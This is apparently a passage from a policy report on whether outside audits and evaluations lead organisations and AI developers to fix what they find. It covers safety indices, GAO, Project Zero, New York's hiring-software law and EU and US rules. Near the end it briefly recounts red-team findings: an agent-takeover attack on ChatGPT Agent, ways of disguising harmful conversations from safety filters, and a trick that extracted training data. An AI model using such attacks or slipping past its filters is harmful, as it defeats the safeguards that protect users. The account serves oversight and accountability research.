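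Another objection is that the repaired classifiers may not be a success at all. Raji and colleagues point out that software which sorts everyone into men and women misclassifies many transgender and non-binary people by design, and that even its correct answers can reinforce stereotypes. Auditing such software for equal accuracy can make the task itself seem acceptable. Microsoft eventually went further than the auditors had asked for, announcing in June 2022 that it would withdraw the features that inferred gender and age from faces.

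The companies made their largest concession in June 2020. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused sales to the police for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to them until a federal law regulated the technology. Campaigners and politicians had been citing *Gender Shades* for two years by then, but the companies took these steps only after protests against racism had spread across the United States. The audit probably does more to explain why people demanded this concession than why the companies made it that month.

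### Grading the same companies every year

*Gender Shades* measured products, but several organisations now repeatedly grade AI developers, hoping that companies will want a better grade next time. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, has done this since December 2024. For each edition, the institute collects evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. A panel of outside experts then grades each company from F (0) to A+ (4.3) in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance.

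The table shows grades from the summer 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, and from the edition in between.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | C+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | C+ | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | C | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | D | 1.32 (D+) |
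| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | D | 0.47 (F) |

Whether the companies improved depends on the starting point. From one summer to the next, six of the seven scores rose and only xAI's fell. The average rose from 1.40 to 1.47, or from 1.43 to 1.60 without xAI. But from winter to summer, four of the seven grades fell and only Meta's rose. OpenAI's lower grade means little, since OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points.

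Most of these changes are too small to interpret, because the institute kept changing its method. It used 33 indicators in summer 2025 and 37 a year later, including new ones on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. Only four of the seven experts on the 2026 panel had been among the six in summer 2025, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. Replacing a strict grader with a lenient one could raise every company's score, but it wouldn't explain why xAI's fell by almost half while the others rose.

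The institute's specific requests are a better test. In 2025 it listed changes that would raise each company's score with "relatively modest effort". It asked Zhipu AI to publish the safety framework the company had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before, and asked DeepSeek to publish a comprehensive one. A year later neither company had published a framework. The institute also asked every company for a first concrete plan for controlling the very advanced AI it intends to build. In 2026 the institute's panel still gave no company more than a D+ in this area, and gave six of the nine it graded an F.

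Some areas did improve. Google DeepMind's grade for risk assessment rose from C- to C+, and xAI's rose from F to D- after the institute had asked it to publish more tests. But the institute also notes that companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. A company that has to write such a document by law will improve its grade whether or not the index influenced it.

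Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower because it scores developers only on what they disclose. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators covering topics such as training data, computing power and how people use their models. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues published the first edition in October 2023.

| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest score | Main change in method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
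| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Developers submitted reports on themselves |
| December 2025 | 13 | About 40 | 95 | The researchers revised the indicators and added new companies |

The rise in 2024 is the clearest effect either index has had. The indicators were the same as six months earlier, and during the exercise developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Asking companies directly and scoring them evidently prompted these disclosures.

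The average then fell back almost to where it started. Some of that fall must come from the harder questions and the new companies, which included DeepSeek and xAI, so the lower average doesn't show that any one developer published less. Still, developers have to make most of these disclosures again for every new model, and the industry as a whole did not sustain the openness it showed in 2024. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 and apparently didn't lose many customers over it.

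### Can a company earn a better grade without behaving better?

A disclosure index rewards a company for publishing a fact, whatever the fact is. If one developer uses twice as much energy as another to train a model, but only the first publishes the amount, the first gets the point and the second doesn't. This isn't a flaw in Stanford's index, which is meant only to measure transparency, but it becomes a problem when journalists or customers treat the score as a measure of responsibility.

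The AI Safety Index is also meant to cover conduct, and some of its indicators do, such as results on safety benchmarks. Others are easy to satisfy without changing conduct. Ten of the 37 indicators in 2026 concerned information sharing. Two of these were whether the company had taken part in the institute's own survey and whether it had endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised, both of which a company could do without its engineers knowing.

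The grades for safety frameworks show the problem best. Between summer 2025 and summer 2026 they rose for Anthropic (C to B-), OpenAI (C to C+), Google DeepMind (D+ to C) and Meta (D+ to C-). In the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute also reported that all four companies had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels. Although their documents had become more detailed, the most demanding promise in them had become easier to keep. The grades rose even though the panel objected strongly to the weaker pledges, which one reviewer called a "moving goalpost".

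Something similar happened with whistleblowing policies. The institute found the quality of Meta's policy reasonable, but wrote that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In 2025 OpenAI was the only company that had published its full policy. It did so because journalists had revealed that the policy contained very restrictive clauses, and the index later gave OpenAI credit for publishing it.

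Disclosure can still lead to better conduct by giving other people something to act on, as OpenAI's system cards did with Codex. But disclosure is then an early step, and somebody has to measure the later steps separately. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments also don't measure those later steps.

### What trials with doctors show

The best measurements of whether an audit changes behaviour come from medicine. In a practice called audit and feedback, someone measures how often a doctor or nurse follows good practice, for example by checking blood pressure or avoiding needless antibiotics, and shows them the result. Because a health service has thousands of doctors, researchers can give feedback to a random half and compare them with the rest, which removes the main weakness of the *Gender Shades* comparison.

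*Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025) reviews these trials for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical research. This latest edition includes 292 studies, up from 140 in the 2012 edition. On average, feedback raised the share of cases in which professionals followed recommended practice by 6.2 percentage points, give or take about two. Doctors who had been following a guideline for 60 of every 100 patients would typically follow it for about 66.

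Results varied widely around that average. The median improvement, which counts every measured outcome equally, was only 2.7 points, and a quarter of the outcomes showed no improvement or a decline. So telling people how they are doing tends to help a little and sometimes does nothing, even when they chose a profession devoted to helping patients and can change their behaviour the next day.

Feedback had larger effects where performance was poor to begin with. The effects also tended to be larger when the feedback covered the individual's own work instead of the whole team's, compared it with the best performers' work, came through a respected local colleague, and included a specific plan of action. In most of the trials, doctors also received something else, often training, so feedback alone may have a smaller effect than the trials suggest.

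The evidence for these features is weaker than the evidence for feedback itself. The trials randomly assigned doctors to feedback, but mostly did not randomly assign the features. Ivers and colleagues had to compare trials that included an action plan with trials that didn't, and these may differ in other ways. For example, a team that writes a good plan may also do other things better.

Even a single letter, which is cheap to send, can have a small but measurable effect. England's chief medical officer wrote to about half of 1,581 general practices that prescribed unusually many antibiotics, telling them that they prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of practices in their area. *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics in general practice* (Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues, 2016) found that the practices that received the letter dispensed 3.3% fewer antibiotics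 over the next six months than those that had not yet received one.

Most medical feedback is private, so it provides little evidence about whether publicity adds anything. *Does publicizing hospital performance stimulate quality improvement efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared Wisconsin hospitals that appeared in a public performance report with hospitals that received their results privately and hospitals that received none. The hospitals in the public report made more efforts to improve, particularly where their scores had been low. This supports the usual reading of *Gender Shades*, though the researchers assigned only the private and no-report groups at random. The public report covered one part of the state, and hospitals there may have differed from the rest.

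An AI developer is harder to influence than a doctor. A doctor who reads that colleagues prescribe fewer antibiotics can write fewer prescriptions, while changing a model takes longer and can reduce sales. But one repair in a popular product reaches every user at once. Microsoft cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by 19 points with one new version, three times the average gain in the medical trials. Its error rate was also high to begin with, and feedback to doctors works best when their initial performance is poor.

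### Keeping recommendations open

Auditors can also keep checking whether their recommendations have been carried out. When GAO reviews a US government agency, it addresses each recommendation to a named official, usually the head of the agency, and lists it in a public database. The recommendation stays open until GAO's staff see evidence that the agency has carried it out, or conclude that it never will or that the issue no longer matters. The staff check on progress at least once a year, and GAO writes to the heads of agencies about the recommendations it considers most urgent.

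By law, an agency has 180 days to tell Congress what it has done about a GAO recommendation. Congress can then ask about it at a hearing or when it decides on the agency's budget. GAO measures its success after four years, because it has found that agencies rarely carry out a recommendation that is still open by then. In recent years, agencies have usually implemented 70% to 80% of recommendations within that time, below GAO's 80% target.

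The share of GAO recommendations that agencies carry out is far above the 14% of serious findings for which the Belfer Center study found a documented response from an AI company, but the two figures measure different things. GAO staff write recommendations so that an agency can carry them out, whereas an evaluator's finding usually describes a problem and leaves the developer to work out the remedy. GAO also discusses drafts with the agency before publishing, so its auditors may drop or soften recommendations the agency would not carry out. And nobody knows how many of the changes the agencies would have made anyway, because there is no comparison group of agencies that GAO doesn't audit.

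An agency can also carry out a recommendation without solving the problem behind it. If GAO recommends that a department write a plan for managing its software, the department can write a poor plan and ignore it. GAO tries to prevent this by checking for evidence of action, but its implementation rate still counts completed recommendations, so it is closer to a record of repairs made than of repairs that passed a retest.

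The easiest thing for AI evaluators to copy would be GAO's record of the status of every recommendation. With it, GAO can say which agencies are slow and which requests have been open for years. The Belfer Center's researchers had to reconstruct that history from scattered documents. A four-year period would be too long for AI models, though. Developers replace most of them well before then, so an evaluator would also have to ask about the successor.

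### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Security researchers set much shorter deadlines. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including Google's own, started in 2014 with a 90-day deadline. It reports a flaw privately to the company responsible and publishes the details after 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed it. Publication lets both customers and criminals read how the attack works. A company that has nearly finished a fix can get 14 more days.

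*A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022), written by a member of the team, reports that companies had fixed 351 (93%) of the 376 flaws the team reported under the deadline between 2019 and 2021. Fixes took 52 days on average in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Only one flaw passed its deadline in 2021 without a fix, though companies used the extra 14 days for about one in seven.

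The deadline probably contributed to this, but the figures can't show how much. They come from the team that set the rule, and they have no comparison group of flaws reported without a deadline. Software companies were also generally getting better at releasing updates. Part of the trend could come from a change in which products the team examined, since some companies fix flaws much faster than others.

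Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compared flaws before and after they became public, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. Once a flaw was public, the chance that the company would release a fix at any given moment was nearly two and a half times as high. Other factors could explain some of the difference because this was not a trial. Flaws become public for many reasons, and one that attackers are already using would get more attention anyway. The result still supports the assumption behind the deadline that companies hurry when outsiders know.

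The threat works because a company that fixes the flaw in time avoids the publicity altogether. *Gender Shades* was going to name the companies whatever they did, though IBM had a new version ready for the conference. Setting the same deadline for every company also spares the researcher from judging each one's excuses.

Deadlines have drawbacks. If a company misses one, its customers are exposed to an attack they may be unable to prevent. A company in a hurry may also release a fix that leaves a related flaw in place. For AI, a strict deadline would also encourage companies to add filters instead of retraining their models, so anyone running a scheme for reporting AI flaws has to decide whether a filter is enough to meet the deadline.

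Project Zero has also started to address the missing public record. In July 2025 it announced a trial in which it would publish, within a week of reporting a flaw, the names of the company and product and the date the 90 days end. Outsiders can therefore see that a finding exists, and later whether the company dealt with it in time. AI companies' concern that publicity would help criminals does not apply to such notices, because they leave out anything that would help an attacker.

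### Which features went with change?

The cases share some features, though none of them has every one in its strongest form.

| Case | Named target | Specific request | Deadline | Repeat measurement | Cost of doing nothing | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Gender Shades* | Yes | Implied: close the gap | A publication date | Yes | Bad press, lost sales | One comparison of five companies |
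| AI Safety Index | Yes | Yes | No | Twice a year | A poor grade | Scores from changing panels |
| Transparency Index | Yes | Yes, as a list of indicators | No | Every year or two | A poor score | Scores with changing indicators |
| Feedback to doctors | Yes, but usually in private | Sometimes | Rarely | Often | Usually none | Hundreds of randomised trials |
| GAO | Yes | Yes | 180 days to respond | At least yearly | Questions from Congress | Completion rates, no comparison group |
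| Project Zero | Yes | Yes, fix this flaw | 90 days | Depends on the flaw | Publication of the attack | A trend, plus a study of disclosure |

Only the first idea in this table, that measuring people's work and showing them the results improves it, rests on a large body of trials. Those trials also give some support to making specific requests and comparing people with the best performers, but that support comes from differences between trials. The evidence for deadlines comes from software companies that were not randomly assigned deadlines. The main example of the power to impose a penalty is GAO, but Congress oversees every agency GAO audits, so there are no audited agencies without that pressure to compare against.

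The two indices are useful here because they had several of these features and achieved little that lasted. They named companies, recommended changes and measured the companies again, but they set no deadlines and attached no consequences to inaction. This suggests that deadlines and consequences are important, though it is an inference from two cases. The indices also called for a credible plan for controlling superhuman AI, which is harder to produce than a retrained face classifier, and a deadline would not have made it much easier.

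These features may also look more effective than they are because of how the cases were chosen. People remember *Gender Shades* because the companies responded. Other audits may have named a company, asked for a specific change and checked for it later, without any result that anyone wrote up. To find out which features work for AI, evaluators could run randomised trials, as the doctors did. A group with 200 findings to report could give developers a publication date for a random half of them and send the rest without one, then retest all 200 after six months.

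## Do laws that require audits also require repairs?

Lawmakers can set deadlines and penalties, which the organisations that grade AI companies can't do. But they have mostly set them for audits and not for repairs. A company that commissions an audit, learns of a serious problem and changes nothing may therefore have fully complied with the law. The table shows what six rules require after a bad result.

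| Rule | Who it applies to | What has to happen after a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 813 (2026) | Evaluators that want state approval | Nothing, since no developer has to undergo an evaluation |
| White House accord (2026) | The six technology companies that signed it | Nothing that a court could enforce |
| New York City's Local Law 144 (2021) | Employers that use certain hiring software | The employer publishes a summary of the results |
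| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 (2022) | Very large online platforms and search engines | The platform replies in writing within a month, and explains any recommendation it rejects |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (2024) | Developers of general-purpose AI models | The European Commission can require mitigations, or restrict or withdraw the model |
| Memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | US federal agencies | The agency stops using a high-impact system that lacks the required safeguards |

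The last two rules demand the most, but the Commission can choose not to use its powers, and federal agencies decide for themselves which of their systems are high-impact.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that scores or screens applicants for jobs or promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) explains the duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor must have examined the software within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the software at least 10 business days before using it.

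The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = share of the group that the software selects / share of the most-selected group that it selects.

If the software selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. A rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate possible discrimination. But an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144. DCWP confirms that this law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, but reminds them that discrimination laws still apply.

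Most of the companies with duties under the law couldn't repair the software anyway, because they lease it from a vendor that trains and maintains the model. The vendor isn't responsible for the audit. An employer that gets a bad audit result can complain to the vendor, switch products or give the scores less weight.

An audit can also hide a problem at a single employer. DCWP lets several employers rely on one audit of their combined records if each has contributed its own data or is using the software for the first time. Suppose the software selects 500 of 1,000 male applicants and 500 of 1,000 female applicants at a large company, but 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at a small one. In the combined records, the selection rate for women is about 95% of the rate for men, but at the small company it is 50%.

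### Who is complying?

A few months after enforcement began, 155 students posed as job seekers and searched 391 employers' websites for audits and notices. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*).

The other 373 employers may not have been breaking the law by not posting an audit. The law covers hiring software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight a score had in a hiring decision. An employer may also use no such software, or still be looking for an auditor. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not those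 that fail to comply.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been that fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason to keep them private. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 30 get a ratio below 0.8. If the other 70 all publish but only two of the 30 do, 97% of the published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8.

The penalties do little to change this calculation. The maximum of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost an employer much more. A published ratio of 0.6 might help someone bring such a case. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has offered employers any protection for audits they publish under a local law.

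City officials were also poor at finding violations. The New York State Comptroller examined the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's auditors rang the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Wright and colleagues had heard of no complaints by the time they published, but with most calls going astray, this is weak evidence that few people had grounds to complain.

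DCWP had also reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, although its procedures called for both. DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including routing complaints properly, training staff, and asking for interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

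The department has since become much more aggressive. *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the first ten months under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. The mayor plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and DCWP has created a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. Its biggest case, over workers' pay, led to a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, which the city announced in September 2026. DoorDash also has to set up a monitoring system that lets DCWP look for further violations. A similar settlement over hiring software would add the follow-up that Local Law 144 doesn't require.

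Local Law 144 still requires only the audit, the published results and the notices, and it gives job seekers no right to sue. The proposed POWER Act, described in Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), would let individuals, workers and non-profit groups sue companies over unfair, deceptive or otherwise unlawful practices. If those practices came to include using unaudited hiring software, enforcement would depend less on 311 staff forwarding calls.

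### When discrimination law does the work

The pressure to repair biased hiring software in New York comes mainly from a different law. In December 2025 the state amended its Human Rights Law to recognise explicitly that a practice can be illegal because of its effects (disparate impact), even if nobody intended to discriminate. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that an employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same need.

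That last condition is close to a duty to repair. If a vendor offers a version of the software that predicts job performance equally well and raises the ratio from 0.6 to 0.9, an employer that keeps the old version will have trouble defending itself. New York's courts had already been allowing such claims, so the change is smaller than it looks. It still matters, partly because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate impact cases a low priority.

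National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois amendment, in force since January 2026, that makes it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. This gives employers a reason to repair biased software, but an employer may not know that its software needs repair unless it measures the effect, which New York City requires.

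The two kinds of law can work against each other, however. Stronger discrimination law makes a bad audit riskier to publish, which gives employers another reason to decide that Local Law 144 doesn't cover their software. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by defining coverage by what the software does, which outsiders can check, instead of by how much weight a manager gives its score. They could also offer employers some legal protection while they fix a problem they have disclosed. I think the first is the better place to start, because legal protection for employers disadvantages people the software has already turned away.

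### Meeting a standard without setting limits

Even an employer or agency that wants to act on an audit needs to know what result is unacceptable. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which auditors could meet a formal standard without deciding this.

US crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse DNA samples that may contain material from several people. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the evidence fits two explanations, for example that the suspect and two strangers left the DNA, or that three strangers did. A high ratio counts against the suspect. Each laboratory must test the software before using it on real cases, and Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits. A standard called ASB 018, published in 2020, sets out what the tests should include.

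Such an audit is meant to find where the software stops being reliable. A laboratory might decide, for example, not to use the software on samples with DNA from five or more people. That would mitigate the problem by keeping unreliable results out of court. In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

Jin and colleagues examined five audit reports, all on a product called STRmix, and found that each could pass as compliant under a permissive reading of the standard. None of the five used the failures observed to rule out any type of DNA sample. Some laboratories did set a range of likelihood ratios, such as 0.001 to 1,000, that they would report as inconclusive. This catches errors within that range, but not a false match with a very high ratio, which is the most dangerous kind of error for a defendant.

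The reports often explained failures away. In one New York City audit, users of the software underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person DNA samples, and some true contributors then went undetected. The same report said a trained analyst would recognise and correct certain wrong results, but the laboratory had not tested this. An earlier report from that laboratory described false matches as "not a failure of STRmix". In Maryland, some tests missed up to 16% of true contributors, but the police laboratory concluded that the software had performed as expected.

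The standard's wording made this possible. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of miscounting contributors, and a laboratory can do both in a paragraph. It describes finding the software's limitations as a purpose of the tests but does not require the laboratory to record them. In at least one federal case, a judge still counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the evidence, so audit washing can acquire legal force even when no one lies.

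The study shows what the standard permits but doesn't measure how often laboratories take advantage of it. Three of the five audits predate the standard, and only Maryland's is presented as complying with it. Jin and colleagues estimate that around 100 such reports exist, and the laboratories that make theirs public may not be typical. Two of the five researchers regularly testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software. But anyone can check the standard's wording, and a law that required AI developers to "address" an auditor's findings would have the same weakness.

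### A duty to answer

The EU's Digital Services Act uses similarly vague language when it tells platforms to take "due account" of an auditor's recommendations. But it differs in also requiring a document and specifying its deadline and contents.

Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines that the EU has designated as very large to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These generally have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor may not charge a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. For either of the last two, the auditor also recommends changes and suggests how long the company should take to make them.

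The platform then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out what it will do. It can reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken to deal with the problem. It must publish the audit and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit, although it may leave out confidential information.

A duty like this would remove most of the uncertainty in the Belfer Center's count, in which 154 of 179 serious findings about AI models had no documented response. Developers would have had to respond to each finding in writing. Some would probably have reported repairs they had not made public, and others would have had to admit doing nothing.

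A company can answer in writing without repairing anything, and a month is too short for many repairs. It could promise to improve its systems and then neglect the work, or reject a recommendation for a reason that sounds better than it is. The yearly audit provides some protection, since the next auditor examines the same duties and can check whether the company kept last year's promises. Because the replies are public, researchers can check too. A platform that breaks the Act also risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which gives it a reason beyond public relations to take the auditor seriously.

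Article 37 covers platforms and search engines, so it applies to an AI model only when a platform or search engine uses the model. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over the models themselves, scheduled to begin in August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a large-scale risk, the Commission can require the developer to mitigate the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. A developer that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

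These powers go beyond what an outside evaluator can do, but the Act calls for mitigation, so a developer might satisfy it with a filter where a repair would be better. The Commission can also negotiate first and make a company's promises binding. That may produce a more workable fix than an order would, because the developer's engineers know better than officials what they can change. But a dangerous model could stay on sale during the negotiations.

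### The new American laws

US states have recently passed several laws on outside evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues summarise them in their paper on independent verification organisations, expert bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, goes furthest towards compulsory auditing. It requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit concerned with catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. Yearly audits suit a company's procedures better than its models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra, so an audit of one model could be out of date long before the next audit. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use the evaluator examined, and that a new version needs a new assessment.

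California has started by setting rules for AI evaluators and auditors, but it doesn't require developers to hire them. Under SB 813, passed in September 2026, an organisation can earn a state designation by demonstrating its expertise, independence and methods. Organisations that want to act as official verifiers must have the designation by 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

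Unlike California, New York City requires employers to get an audit but doesn't approve the auditors. California's approach may be easier to fix, because a later law could require developers to use evaluators that the state has already vetted. Until then, a developer that expects an unfavourable result can choose not to request an evaluation.

A Connecticut law passed in May 2026 set up a pilot in which the state can choose up to five verification organisations to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. The pilot would be a good opportunity to record what each developer did about each finding, which would cost little with at most five organisations involved. Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether such organisations would be useful. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require licensed evaluators to assess large developers every six months.

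At the federal level, the main agreement so far is voluntary. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An outside auditor who reports directly to a company's board could get a finding to people with the authority to act on it. But nobody can take a signatory to court for ignoring the auditor. Wang and colleagues could find public evidence for only about half of what the average company had promised in the last set of voluntary commitments to the White House.

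### Fix it or stop using it

The US government has set itself a stricter rule than it has set for AI companies. Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House's budget office, gave federal agencies a year to put safeguards on their high-impact uses of AI, such as those that affect people's health or rights. The safeguards included testing each system before deployment, assessing its impact, monitoring it for harm, training staff and giving people a way to appeal. If a system did not have these safeguards by 3 April 2026, the agency had to stop using it.

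For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the risk management deadline and compared their answers with the lists of AI uses that agencies publish.

| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its updated list showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labor | It had met the requirements, and had paused or ended any use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
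| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Entries on the safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and four uses taken out of deployment |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards | Monitoring still in development and the independent review not complete |
| State | It had ended no uses | One high-impact pilot retired, and no details of an appeal process for the other two uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | It was still checking its systems | One system reclassified as not high-impact, and another still short of the requirements |
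| Energy | No reply | Two uses of Microsoft's Copilot reclassified as not high-impact |

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security neither answered nor posted an updated list. Homeland Security has one of the most controversial high-impact systems, an app called Mobile Fortify that identifies people from photographs taken during law enforcement operations. The department had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, because everyone knew the deadline was coming.

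The rule seems to have had some effect. Veterans Affairs took four systems out of use, and two other agencies said they had paused, ended or removed those that fell short. No court or regulator had to order them to do so. But FedScoop's report doesn't show why each system was dropped, and agencies often drop experimental software anyway. Veterans Affairs also filled in the entries for its 90 remaining systems itself, so the entries don't show whether the safeguards it reported work.

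Reclassifying a system was an easier way to comply. In updates posted around the deadline, the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified three systems as not high-impact, which released them from the requirements. The Energy Department may well have been right about an office assistant like Copilot, and the EPA could have been right about its records system. Employers in New York City have the same option when they decide that a score wasn't the main factor in a hiring decision. Agencies would find it harder to reclassify systems for convenience if they had to publish their reasons each time.

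The memorandum also allows waivers when a safeguard would create an "unacceptable impediment" to an agency's critical work. Agencies had hardly used them by April. The Energy Department reported one, which waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not class the tool as high-impact. Agencies have to report waivers publicly, but a system that an agency never labels as high-impact may attract no attention.

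The published lists showed that NASA's answer did not match its paperwork, but only once a journalist compared them. Inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside federal agencies, do such checks routinely. Like GAO, they generally keep a recommendation open until they see evidence of action, and they report to Congress twice a year on open recommendations. If an inspector general had recommended an independent review of NASA's system, the agency's assurance that it had proper safeguards would not have been enough to close the recommendation.

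## What arrangements make developers answer outside findings?

When an outsider finds a problem in an AI model, the developer's obligations depend mostly on what the two sides agreed before testing began. AI developers have no inspector general to keep a finding open until they prove they have dealt with it.

### Private reports during testing

The simplest arrangement is a private report, with the model's launch as the main deadline. Around the time of the launch, a developer lets outsiders test the model. They tell the developer's engineers about a weakness, and the engineers make a change and let the outsiders test again.

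On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's other protections at first seemed to make the flaws harmless. CAISI then combined the flaws with an attack that takes over the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

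This was unusually quick, probably because the flaws were in ordinary software around the model, where a programmer can find the faulty code. They were also easy to retest. If an attack works half the time and a fix has done nothing, the chance that ten attempts in a row will all fail is only about one in a thousand.

UK AISI worked on a harder problem, the safeguards against using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. Some led to engineering fixes, and others led OpenAI to change how it enforced its policies or to train its filters further. OpenAI did not say how long these changes took.

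Anthropic gave none either in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, but it described one response that went beyond the reported case. The testers had found a way to disguise harmful conversations from Anthropic's filters. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks instead of blocking only that disguise. This repaired the safeguards but was still only a mitigation for the model behind them, which could presumably still give a harmful answer if an attack got past the new filters.

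These accounts show that private reporting can lead to real changes within days, but not how often it does, because each company chose which cases to describe and neither listed the reports it decided not to act on.

A tester whose report is ignored may also be unable to say so publicly. When METR (2026) published its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. That requirement can discourage a tester from complaining about an unrepaired fault, even if the company never withholds approval.

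Developers don't usually describe repair as the purpose of outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards, or add evidence for them. A tester can do either without learning what the developer changed.

### Reports from people nobody invited

Outsiders who have no agreement with the developer uncover many faults. In July 2023, for example, researchers including Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini found a trick that made ChatGPT recite parts of its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the 90-day wait customary in software security. They warned that blocking the trick would not solve the underlying problem, because the model would still have memorised the data.

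Nasr and his colleagues knew whom to contact and which customs to follow. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025), proposes a system for researchers who don't. A researcher would fill in a standard report that identifies the system and its version, explains how to reproduce the flaw and estimates how serious it is. The developer would promise not to sue or close the accounts of researchers who tested in good faith and followed published rules. A coordination centre would then pass the report to every company whose systems might have the same flaw, and help them agree on when to make it public.

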